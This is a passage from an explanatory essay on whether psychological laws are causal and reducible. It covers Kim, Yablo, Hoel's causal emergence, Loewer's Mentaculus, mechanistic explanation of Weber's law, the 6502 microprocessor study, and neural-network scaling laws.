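The argument also applies to laws that are only about thoughts. Suppose the smell of chlorine reminds someone of the pool where she learned to swim. Kim argued that one mental state can cause another only by causing the brain state on which the second depends, and that brain state already has a physical cause. The physiologists Mill opposed held much the same view.

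If Kim is right, an unreduced law about wanting and acting is like the correlation between barometers and storms, useful for prediction but not for explanation. Reduction would avoid this by making the second premise false. If wanting coffee just is a certain kind of brain state, the want has all the effects the brain state has. Kim thought that wants and beliefs could be reduced, at least one species at a time. He did not think the way pain feels could be reduced, and he accepted that the feeling probably has no effects.

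The argument may also rule out causes outside psychology, because many other properties are multiply realised. Kim pointed out that a whole can have physical powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can break someone's toe, though no particle in it could. This allows properties like weight to be causes, but on Fodor's view being money does not correspond to any physical property, so the fact that Ann's coins are money would never cause anyone to serve her. Block added in 2003 that if physics has no lowest level, each level would lose its causal powers to the level below, and nothing would cause anything.

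### Red and scarlet

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. When it pecks at a scarlet patch, Yablo thought, it does so because the patch is red. The patch's being scarlet also guarantees that the pigeon pecks, but scarlet is more specific than necessary, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. The patch's being coloured is too general to be the cause, since the pigeon ignores blue. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it includes as much detail as the effect requires and no more.

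Ann's want may similarly be a more proportional cause of her crossing the road than the exact state of her brain. If a few thousand nerve cells had fired a millisecond later, she would still have wanted coffee and crossed. But the detailed brain state may be the more proportional cause of the exact path her left foot took. Psychologists rarely try to predict such paths, so their laws would lose little if wants caused only actions described more broadly, such as crossing the road.

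Yablo also needs the want to relate to the brain state as red does to scarlet. Scarlet and crimson are ways of being red that differ in colour, but two brain states that make up the same want needn't differ in anything we would call a way of wanting. This weakens the comparison but not the point about the right amount of detail.

A more serious doubt is whether proportionality identifies the cause or only the most useful explanation. A trainer who says that the pigeon pecked because the patch was scarlet gives an unnecessary detail, but it seems too strong to say that the scarlet had no effect. If it did have one, the red and the scarlet can both be causes without competing, which is all a defender of mental causes needs.

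### Making a difference

Woodward's test for causes supports the same conclusion, since it concerns what would happen if someone changed one thing, not what was sufficient for the effect. In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea to show that a higher-level property can sometimes exclude the lower-level one as a cause. They count a property as making a difference to an effect if the effect would occur with the property and not without it.

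Suppose Ann's want for coffee this morning consists in brain state *N*₁. If she had not been in *N*₁, she would probably have been in *N*₂, which also makes up a want for coffee, and she would still have crossed. So *N*₁ made no difference to whether she crossed. But if she had not wanted coffee, she would have stayed where she was, so the want made a difference.

The result changes if the most likely alternative to *N*₁ is a state in which she wants coffee but a small stroke keeps her from acting. Without *N*₁ she would then have stayed put despite wanting coffee, so *N*₁ made the difference and the want as such did not. List and Menzies conclude that whether the physical excludes the mental is a question of fact, and that the answer varies from case to case. For example, the exact settings of the crabs' stomach circuits made a difference to the rhythm in warm water but hardly any in cool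 water.

Woodward's account has its own difficulty. He defines an intervention on Ann's belief as one that affects what she does only through the belief, but nobody can change her belief without changing her brain, which also moves her legs. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that nobody can therefore intervene on a belief, so beliefs would not count as causes. Woodward amended the definition so that a change in whatever makes up the belief does not count as a separate route to the effect. We already make the same allowance when someone heats a gas and so changes the energy of its molecules. But the amendment won't persuade anyone who thinks the brain and the belief are rival causes.

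Kim thought that all such accounts addressed a different question. He drew on Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production. If a plant dies because a gardener forgot to water it, its death depends on what she failed to do, but she did not produce the death by acting on the plant. Kim thought that to be agents we need our wants to produce our actions, and that it isn't enough that we would have acted differently without them.

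Yet the idea that a cause must produce its effect fits even muscles poorly. In a resting muscle, one protein blocks the sites where others would attach and pull. A nerve signal releases calcium, which moves the blocking protein aside. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2000 that many ordinary causes work like this, by removing an obstacle. If removing an obstacle doesn't count as causing, then nerve signals don't cause movements.

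Fundamental physics gives Kim's exclusion argument little support. Loewer (2011) points out in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics* that its laws do not mention causes. They relate the whole state of an isolated system at one time to its whole state at another, and with some qualifications they work equally well in either direction of time. So physics supports the argument's first premise only if "sufficient cause" means an earlier state that settles what happens. The third premise is plausible for causes that work like pushes, because if one man pushed a car all the way up a hill, there was nothing left for another to do. It is much less plausible for states that merely settle an outcome, because the positions of all the pieces on a chessboard can settle that the king is in check without making the bishop that gives check irrelevant.

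This is a good reason to reject the exclusion argument, but it does not show that the want has some power that Ann's brain and surroundings lack. Non-reductive physicalists should not claim that the want has such a power.

### Measuring causes in bits

The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to show by calculation that a higher-level description can capture more causation than a complete lower-level one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, used a quantity called effective information. Imagine putting a system into each of its possible states equally often and recording the state that follows. Effective information measures how much each setting tells us about the next state:

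effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once we know the setting.

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If *n* outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits.

One of Hoel's examples has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three with equal probability. From state 4, it always stays there. If we set the system to each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so our uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing that the system was set to 4 removes this uncertainty. Knowing that it was set to 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

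We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as *A* and call state 4 *B*. *A* always leads to *A*, and *B* to *B*. If we set the system to each half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing which one we set removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than before. Hoel calls this gain causal emergence.

Hoel compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. A sender who chose among all four states would make many errors, because the receiver could not tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, but she could send one bit at a time without error by choosing only between *A* and *B*. Similarly, if individual nerve cells fire unreliably but groups of them respond reliably, a description of the groups might have more effective information than a description of the individual cells.

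But the gain in this example comes entirely from changing how often we set each state. To set *A* half the time, we have to set states 1, 2 and 3 each a sixth of the time and state 4 half the time. With these weights, the ungrouped system also has an effective information of 1 bit (1.79 − 0.79). If we instead keep the original weights, *A* gets three quarters of the settings and *B* one quarter, and the grouped system has only 0.81 bits.

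| How often we set states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel recognises that grouping changes the weights, and thinks this is how higher-level descriptions make better use of a system. He justifies equal weights by comparing them to a randomised trial, in which the experimenter's choices do not depend on what usually happens. But the comparison does not determine *which* states to weight equally. He also suggests that some of the weights may come from nature. To apply this to Ann, we would need to know how often her brain is in each of its states, which depends on her life as well as on how her brain works.

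The choice of grouping also causes trouble when it combines states that behave differently. In another of Hoel's examples, grouping seven of eight states raises the effective information from 0.81 bits to 1, even though one of the seven never leads to the sixth or seventh state and another does so three times in seven. The group may be like total cholesterol, an example Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used in 2004. Raising someone's total cholesterol could affect her heart differently depending on which type of cholesterol went up, so "raise total cholesterol" does not describe one definite intervention. A psychologist who groups very different brain states as a single desire could have the same problem.

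*Emergence* (2025), a review of research in several sciences, notes that applying Hoel's original theory requires a strategy for grouping states. Searching every grouping quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) reports that there are 4,140 ways to group just eight states.

### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that the original theory was incomplete. It picked out a single best level of description and missed some cases where grouping states seems to help. Suppose six states form two sets of three, and from each state the system moves at random within its own set. The effective information is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3, or 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit if we treat each set as a single state. Grouping therefore yields no gain under the original theory, even though only the grouped system is perfectly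 predictable.

The revised measure is determinism plus specificity, minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has few possible successors, and specificity is high when different states lead to different successors. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the effective information divided by its maximum, which is log₂ *n* for *n* states. The six ungrouped states score 1/2.58, or 0.39, and the two groups score 1. In the four-state example, grouping raises the score from 0.41 to 1.

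Hoel still recommends equal weights but no longer needs them to find a gain from grouping. With the original weights, grouping the states in the four-state example raises the score from 0.41 to 0.81. The information stays at 0.81 bits, but the score doubles because we divide by a maximum of 1 bit instead of 2. The higher score means that the grouped description leaves less uncertainty relative to the number of states it distinguishes. This is an advantage when choosing how to describe a system, but it is not additional influence on what the system does.

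The new theory also divides credit among several levels. It starts from the most detailed description, groups states step by step, and credits each step with what it adds to the score. Jansma and Hoel extend this to every possible sequence of groupings. In one system with six states, the detailed description scores 0.63, one grouping scores 0.13 and another 0.84. Most groupings are useless, just as grouping a computer's transistors at random wouldn't help anyone understand the computer.

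The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, read Hoel and his colleagues as claiming that scientific reductionism is false. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson's criticisms seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. In his 2025 paper, Hoel describes the higher levels in his examples as fully reducible, though he thinks their gains in score are not reducible. He also no longer holds that a higher level can override the lower one.

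Hoel accepts that grouping states gains nothing if every detailed state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. Classical physics describes isolated systems this way. Hoel replies that this could be true only of a model of the entire universe, and that nobody could intervene on such a system from outside. For a brain that someone can study, with noise and influences the model leaves out, a higher-level description could well score better. Whether a description in terms of wants and beliefs does is an empirical question that we cannot answer from Hoel's small examples.

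### Why is there anything except physics?

Fodor found it mysterious that so many different arrangements of particles should all move in ways that produce reliable laws about money or minds. Loewer recalls that Fodor liked to tell a story in which God gave the angels a list of the psychological laws he wanted and left them to invent whatever physics would make those laws hold.

On Loewer's reading, Fodor thought the special sciences have laws over and above those of physics. Loewer asks us to compare two universes with the same physical facts and laws, where Gresham's law is an additional basic law in only one. People hoard the same coins in both universes. If governments had acted differently in the same way in both, people's hoarding would still have matched, because physics settles that too. Economists in the two universes would have the same evidence and make the same predictions. The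 extra law would therefore do nothing, except perhaps ensure that people would still hoard good money if the laws of physics were different, which nobody could test.

Loewer still has to explain why there are such regularities. The laws of motion alone imply very few of them. Those laws allow the particles of the Moon to fly apart, and an ice cube in a pail of warm water to disperse with the water into a cloud shaped like the Queen. To explain the regularities, as with the second law of thermodynamics, we also need to know which possible arrangements of particles are probable.

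Loewer adopts the philosopher David Albert's proposal to add two assumptions to the laws of motion. The first is that the universe began in the low-entropy state that the second law requires. The second is a uniform probability distribution over all the arrangements of particles that could have made up that state. Together, the laws and assumptions give a probability to every possible history of the universe. Loewer and Albert call this combination the Mentaculus, after a character's "probability map" of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

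Loewer conjectures that every law of the special sciences follows from these probabilities. To derive Gresham's law, we would consider only histories that contain societies, money and the law's other conditions, and in which a government introduces bad money. In most of these histories, weighted by probability, people hoard the good money. The belief-desire generalisation would likewise be about the probability that someone with a certain want and belief acts, given a normal background.

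The same probabilities could make wants causes. As a first attempt, Loewer suggests that *C* causes *E* if *C* comes earlier and

P(*E*, given *C* and *B*) > P(*E*, given *B*),

where *B* is the background. Suppose that people in Ann's situation cross the road in 30 per cent of the possible histories, but in 80 per cent of those in which they want coffee. The want then counts as a cause, even though every one of these histories also has a complete physical description. The formula needs refining, because a falling barometer also raises the probability of a storm. And Kim would say that it concerns dependence, not production.

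Loewer's answer also addresses an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. A physicist could in principle trace the particles involved in every conception and add up the results, but the pattern might still look like a huge coincidence. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained the pattern by natural selection. Loewer agrees that the physicist's account is incomplete, but argues that an extra law of biology would not complete it if physics already implied the pattern. If his conjecture is right, the probabilities would complete it by showing that such a pattern was to be expected and did not depend on an unusual arrangement of particles.

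This gives reductionists most of what they wanted. Psychological laws would be true because of physics, and psychology would have no basic laws or powers of its own. But the physics that makes those laws true would include more than the laws of motion. Psychologists would keep their own concepts, methods and evidence, and they can have good reason to believe a law without knowing how physics makes it true. A physicist would still need a bridge law to pick out the histories in which Ann wants coffee.

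Frisch (2010), in *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann*, argues that Loewer's own view of laws leaves psychology with more than this. Loewer holds that the laws are the statements in whichever summary of the world best balances simplicity and informativeness. Frisch argues that if "best" depends partly on what is useful to people, the laws of the special sciences belong in the summary too. Adding Gresham's law makes the summary a little longer, but it gives people information they could never work out from the rest. If Frisch is right, psychological laws could be laws in their own right without adding an extra force to the world.

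Loewer presents his claim as a conjecture, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it for laws about wanting and believing. If people usually avoided what they wanted, someone could just as easily conjecture that the initial probabilities made that likely. The conjecture explains what would make a psychological generalisation a law, but not why people act on their wants. We would have to find out how their brains work to explain that.

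## Can a mechanism explain a psychological regularity without replacing it?

Someone who watches a mouth form "ga" while a recording plays "ba" will often hear "da". Psychologists call this the McGurk effect. If she asks why, we could tell her that people usually hear "da" in these conditions, but this only describes what happened to her in more general terms. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins (2000) argues that all of psychology's so-called laws likewise describe without explaining. Psychologists call most of them effects, and an effect is something to explain. Cummins compares people who explain by citing such laws to the doctors in Molière's play who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

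One of his other examples comes from physics. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. For *n* = 3, 4, 5 and so on, the wavelength in nanometres is

364.56 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4).

With *n* = 3 this gives 656, and hydrogen does have a red line there. The formula is very accurate, but it doesn't explain why the line is there. Niels Bohr offered an explanation in 1913, when he proposed that an electron in the atom can have only certain energies and gives off light when it drops to a lower one.

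Cummins thinks that the laws of a special science, which he calls "laws in situ", describe what a particular kind of system does because of how it is put together. We would explain what a liver does by looking at what it is made of and how its parts work together, not by deriving everything it does from a few axioms about livers. If he is right, finding out how people manage to act on their wants matters more than deriving the belief-desire generalisation.

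He goes too far in denying that laws like these explain anything. On Woodward's account, the McGurk effect helps explain why this listener heard "da", because she would have heard "ba" with her eyes shut. But it can't explain why sight affects hearing.

### Two ways to multiply

According to Cummins, psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. They do this by functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler ones and shows how these combine. A factory can build a car because each worker on the line can do one simple job and the jobs come in the right order. The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. A cook who can bake a cake can measure, mix and judge when the oven is hot, but the whole cook does each of these things.

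Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method children learn at school, multiplying digit by digit and adding up the results. The other adds the same number over and over, so it takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. Both have the same capacity, but only the second shows this "linearity effect", which is a by-product of how it multiplies. Many of the effects that psychologists discover may be by-products of this kind, but they can still help us choose between two theories of the same capacity.

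The British neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in his 1982 book *Vision*. He used three levels to describe any system that processes information. The computational level specifies what the system works out, which for both machines is the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level specifies the steps, and here the machines differ. The implementation level specifies what carries out the steps, such as cogs or transistors. Marr thought people could study the computational level without knowing the implementation.

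Cummins doubts that this is always possible. In chess, there is no single correct move in each position for a good player to work out, so we can hardly specify the capacity to play well without describing a way of choosing moves.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a functional analysis can be a full explanation without identifying any physical parts. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) argues that it can. Once we know that the second machine multiplies by adding repeatedly, we understand why multiplying by 24 takes it twice as long as multiplying by 12, whatever the machine is made of. But we need evidence that it adds repeatedly, because a third machine could multiply by the school method and then wait before answering, so that its response times match the second's.

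The same problem affects explanations by wants and beliefs. In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as if into a mill and finding only parts that push one another, with nothing to explain a perception. Cummins draws the modest lesson that an explanation of Ann's behaviour by what she wants and believes may describe one way to produce that behaviour, but we can't be sure her brain does it that way until we know how brains carry wants and beliefs.

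### Parts, activities and organisation

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known account of mechanisms in 2000. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. In a toilet cistern, the entities include a float, an arm and a valve. The float rises with the water and lifts the arm, which closes the valve. This explains why the cistern always refills to the same height.

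Craver proposed in 2007 that we can find out which parts belong to a mechanism by changing the parts to see whether the whole behaves differently, and by changing what the whole is doing to see whether the parts change. Bending the float arm in a cistern changes the height to which the water fills, and flushing the cistern makes the arm drop, so the arm is part of the mechanism. Repainting the lid doesn't affect how the cistern fills, so the lid's colour plays no part.

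Critics have raised two objections to this test. The first is that it seems too permissive. Doing a hard sum increases blood flow to some areas of the brain, and cutting off the blood would stop the sum, but blood flow hardly explains how anyone does arithmetic. Craver replied that interfering with a mere background condition usually disrupts nearly everything else too. The second objection came in 2016, when Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter extended Baumgartner's earlier objection about beliefs to mechanisms. They argued that nobody can change what the whole does without directly changing some of its parts. Flushing the cistern, for example, *is* lifting a plug and letting the water out. This seems right, but a plumber can still flush it to learn which other parts respond.

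Unlike Nagel's derivations, an explanation like the plumber's doesn't have to state the laws of physics it relies on, and most of it describes how one kind of device is built.

A valid derivation can also run in the wrong direction, from effect to cause. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. A mechanistic explanation has to follow the actual causes.

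Unlike a bridge law, a mechanism doesn't have to fit every case. A plumber can explain cisterns with floats one way and cisterns with electronic sensors another. Anyone who knows the mechanism also expects some exceptions. If the float leaks and sinks, the valve stays open and the cistern overflows.

But the two approaches are compatible. If we know the length of the arm and the size of the float, we can calculate the water level, and that calculation is a derivation.

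### A mechanism for Weber's law

In *The mechanistic foundation of Weber's law* (2019), Pardo-Vazquez, Castiñeiras-de Saa and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this law of perception. They trained rats to put their noses into a central hole, which started a burst of noise in tiny headphones, slightly louder in one ear. The rat could leave the hole at any time, and it got a drop of water if it then went to the hole on the louder side. If it chose the wrong side, it had to wait ten seconds before trying again.

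The researchers varied both the difference in loudness between the ears, from 1.5 to 6 decibels, and the average loudness, which was 20, 40 or 60 decibels. A difference in decibels corresponds to a ratio of sound pressures (6 decibels is about twice the pressure), so Weber's law implies that a rat's accuracy should depend on the difference in decibels but not on the average loudness. For the five rats as a group, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three loudness levels, although two of the rats did differ at the quietest level, where one did better and the other worse.

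Average loudness did affect how long the rats took. With quiet sounds, their fast, typical and slow times all lengthened by about the same factor. Suppose that with loud sounds a rat takes 150 milliseconds on its fastest trials, 200 on typical ones and 300 on slow ones. If its typical time with quiet sounds is 240 milliseconds, or 1.2 times as long, its fastest times will be about 180 and its slow ones about 360. Stretching the times from one loudness level in this way accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the shape of the distribution of times at another.

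Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues call this regularity time–intensity equivalence in discrimination. The Champalimaud Foundation, where they did the work, says on its page *Psychophysical Laws* that it "subsumes" Weber's law. If making both sounds louder has exactly the same effect as speeding up the clock, then louder sounds can't change which side the rat chooses. Cummins would point out that this explains one effect by a broader one, and that we still need to know what produces the broader effect.

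The proposed mechanism is a race between two groups of nerve cells, one for each ear. The cells fire spikes at random moments, at an average rate that rises with the sound pressure *s* as *s*^λ. Something in the brain tracks the difference between the two groups' spike counts. When either group leads by θ spikes, the rat goes to that group's side.

Weber's law follows in a few steps. Each spike moves the count one step towards one side or the other. The odds that the next spike comes from the louder side are *r*₁ to *r*₂, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the firing rates for the louder and quieter ears. By a standard result about random walks, the odds that the louder side is first to lead by θ spikes are (*r*₁/*r*₂)^θ to 1. Since the rates go up as *s*^λ, the chance of a correct choice is

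P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (*s*₂/*s*₁)^λθ),

where *s*₁ is the pressure at the louder ear and *s*₂ the pressure at the quieter one. Only their ratio appears in the formula, so making both sounds ten times as intense in pressure changes nothing. But it does make both groups fire faster, so the race ends sooner.

The researchers estimated λ at about 0.089 and θ at about 48. With these values, a sound with 29 per cent more pressure in one ear (2.2 decibels) makes the cells on that side fire only about 2.3 per cent faster, and the next spike has a 50.6 per cent chance of coming from the louder side. But if the choice goes to the first side that leads by 48 spikes, it is correct about 75 per cent of the time. The rats also needed about 2.2 decibels to be right that often. The researchers chose the values to fit the rats' accuracy, so this agreement does not test the model. The timing data provide a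 better test. The researchers used only the loudest and quietest sounds to work out how loudness affects timing, and the model then predicted the times for the middle level well.

They also argued that few other mechanisms would work. They considered a wide range of models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit, and worked out which would stretch the times uniformly. Apart from one family that requires implausibly exact coincidences, the models that do this must meet four conditions. The variance of the evidence must be proportional to its average, as it is for randomly timed spikes. The response to intensity must follow a power law. The limit must stay fixed, and the evidence must not leak away over time. The rate of a leak would not depend on loudness, so slow decisions about quiet sounds would lose more of their evidence than fast decisions about loud ones.

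The mechanism also implies that Weber's law should fail if the experimenter cuts the sound off before either side has won the race. The rat then has to choose while the race is unfinished, and it will have progressed less with a quiet sound than with a loud one. The researchers tested this with four rats, stopping the sounds after as little as 50 milliseconds. Accuracy fell at both levels of loudness, but more at the quieter one. With a hedged version of Weber's law, we could have attributed this failure to interference, but we need the mechanism to explain what the interference is and roughly when it matters.

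This looks very much like a reduction in Nagel's sense, because a law about firing rates, together with a link between a lead in spikes and a choice, implies a corrected version of Weber's law. But nobody need give up the original law, which remains true of the rats' behaviour within its limits. Without it, the researchers would not have known what to explain.

The researchers didn't record from the relevant nerve cells or find where the brain keeps count, so their explanation is closer to Cummins's functional analysis than to a list of parts. They also don't know why θ is about 48, which leaves open why the Weber fraction has the value it has, even if we know why it stays constant. In the model, doubling θ would cut the smallest difference a rat can detect by almost half. But the rats did no better when they could earn more water on the hard trials, so something other than effort seems to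 limit θ.

It is also unclear how widely the mechanism applies. Rats have a brain circuit that evolved to locate sounds by comparing input from the two ears, and people who compare weights or lines may not use anything similar. The researchers found the same stretching of response times in nine people, but they had excluded two others whose accuracy clearly violated Weber's law. The model also doesn't explain the near miss for pure tones, because changing θ or λ would alter how well a rat discriminates but leave the fraction the same at every loudness.

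*Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* describes a different mechanism, in which two groups of simulated cells each excite themselves and suppress the other until one dominates. Weber's law holds approximately in this model, although the cells' input rises in direct proportion to the stimulus instead of following a power law. The Weber fraction drifts slightly with intensity, roughly as it does in some experiments, and response times stretch only approximately uniformly. The closer the stretching in real animals is to exactly uniform, the stronger the evidence against this model. But the two mechanisms could each be right about different senses, in which case Weber's law would be multiply realised even within one animal.

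### Is this reduction?

The American philosopher John Bickle thinks that neuroscientists already reduce psychology to molecular biology, without Nagel's bridge laws. They alter a molecule in a living animal and see how the animal behaves. One of his favourite examples is CREB, a protein that switches on genes in nerve cells. In 1994 Alcino Silva and his colleagues studied mice that lacked the main forms of it. Half an hour after a shock, the mice froze with fear when they returned to the place where it had happened, as normal mice do. A day later they froze much less. Bickle concludes that we have explained how short-term memories become long-term ones, and that psychological accounts of the process are now useful only for guiding further research.

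Craver sees such experiments as part of an explanation that covers several levels. When a mouse learns its way around a maze, its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a sort of map. Forming the map requires connections between cells to grow stronger, which in turn requires certain molecules to open channels in the cells. Each level helps explain the one above. On this view, we still need to know about the map even if we know about CREB.

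Craver's account fits the mouse experiment better. The experimenters needed the psychological distinction between short-term and long-term memory to interpret their result. A mouse that fails to freeze might not have felt the shock, or might be unable to stay still. The test at half an hour rules out both possibilities. The finding that memories don't last without CREB also doesn't explain how a mouse remembers one place and not another.

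Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that philosophers like Craver are closer to Bickle than they admit. They look for a kind of mechanism that occurs whenever the psychological phenomenon does, and treat the two as the same thing. The mechanism, he writes, "explains the phenomenon by being the phenomenon". This is type identity, so it commits mechanists to reducing psychological kinds. He thinks the reduction fails because brain networks keep changing what they do, and different networks can support the same mental state.

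His argument succeeds against anyone who expects each psychological kind to have just one mechanism, but Craver's test doesn't require this. If rats compare sounds by one mechanism and people compare weights by another, each mechanism can explain the cases it produces, and Weber's law is not identical with either of them. Molina Marchese could reply that within each group we still identify a kind of comparison with a kind of mechanism. That is true, but it is the local reduction Kim recommended, and a mechanist can accept it without agreeing with Bickle that we can then do without psychology.

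### Testing the methods on a computer chip

A method for finding mechanisms is hard to test on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that people understand completely. They had a full wiring map of its 3,510 transistors, so they could simulate the chip and record or change anything in it.

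For behaviour, they used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. About 1,560 of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference to any. Removing any one of the other 400 or so stopped one or two of the games, in some cases only Donkey Kong.

A neuroscientist who found a brain area like that might conclude that it was responsible for Donkey Kong. But no transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each does something very simple, such as helping to add two binary digits, which one game may need and another may not. Other methods had similar results. For example, the activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they don't control brightness.

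These results count against Bickle's standard. The experimenters could intervene on the smallest relevant parts one by one and observe the effect on behaviour, but they still didn't learn how the chip works. Engineers explain the chip in terms of adders, registers (small stores for numbers) and the instructions that use them, all of which lie at levels between the transistors and the games. The results also show a limit of Craver's test. If disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong, and the transistor switches on and off as the game runs, it passes the test and is therefore part of the mechanism, but we still don't know what it does there.

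Defenders of neuroscience have some good replies. Jonas and Kording claim only that many methods fall short when researchers use them "naïvely", and few neuroscientists would rely on lesions alone. Removing single transistors is a strange test, because brains usually work well enough after losing a single cell. Removing whole adders or registers might have been more informative. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that engineers might be satisfied with a description of the chip in terms of such modules. It adds that we don't know what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy. The chip is therefore a less reliable guide to the brain, though the brain is still just as hard to understand.

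The chip also differs from a brain in that its instructions for playing Donkey Kong are stored outside it, on a cartridge, and the same chip will run any game. Much of what an animal has learned is stored in the connections between its nerve cells, so we might learn more about a particular behaviour from damage to specific connections than from damage to specific transistors.

Another approach is to start with a precise regularity in behaviour and ask which mechanisms could produce it, as in the study of Weber's law. Someone could do the same with the chip. The 6502 has no circuit for multiplying, so programmers usually make it multiply by shifting and adding binary digits, with one addition for each 1 in the multiplier. In binary, 127 has seven 1s and 128 has only one, so the chip takes longer to multiply by 127 than by 128. Anyone who noticed this would have a good clue to how the program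 multiplies, whereas removing a transistor from the adder would only have stopped the chip from multiplying.

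## Which regularities of trained neural networks are only averages?

Nobody writes the steps by which a language model answers a question, whereas a programmer wrote the program that makes a 6502 multiply and could explain every step. The model's designers decide how its artificial cells connect and give each connection a random initial strength, called a weight. The network then predicts the next word in many texts. After each batch of predictions, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the average error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network's behaviour results from a vast number of these adjustments.

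Researchers can observe the training of a neural network far better than anyone can observe a brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, every unit's activity and every update, and that they know the exact rule by which the weights change. They think the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the process, not difficulty observing it. Yet the most precise laws researchers have found so far are about averages.

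### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or part of one). Its loss on that token depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. If this was a half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it was 1 in 1,024, the loss is 10 bits. A scaling law is about the average loss over a very large number of tokens. The usual formula is

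*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ,

where *L* is the average loss on text the network has not seen before, *N* is the number of weights and other adjustable numbers in the network (its parameters), and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, since even an ideal predictor cannot always know the next word. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from the results of many training runs. If *a* is 1/3, making the network eight times as large halves the second term.

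Like Weber's law, this equation relates statistics, so it doesn't tell us how well a network will predict any particular word.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss fell as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for size was 0.076, so each doubling of the network cut the loss by about 5 per cent. They concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger networks. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 networks for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found instead that size and data should grow at the same rate. Their network Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier one, Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. It took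 the same amount of computation and did better on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that one of their three sets of estimates did not fit their data, and that its margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. The corrected estimates agreed with the other two methods, so the advice about size and data still held. But the constants remain less certain than the shape of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that in nearly all cases the constants depended on which range of results the researchers fitted.

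Many researchers had also concluded that the laws break down for small networks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute this apparent breakdown to poor tuning. Before training a network, someone has to choose settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size of network, they could not find a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate, even for networks with only 4 million parameters. Small networks are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, about 8 per cent of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

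So the law describes the best network of each size that anyone could train, rather than a typical one. It is a hedged law, but the hedge is better justified than most, because researchers can say what interferes, and their results come closer to the law as they remove more of the interference, as with Newton's first law. Even so, Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating far from small networks, because small errors in the constants produce growing errors in the predictions.

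### From average loss to particular tasks

People who use a language model care less about its average loss than about whether it can answer their questions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance improved predictably as the loss fell. It did on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

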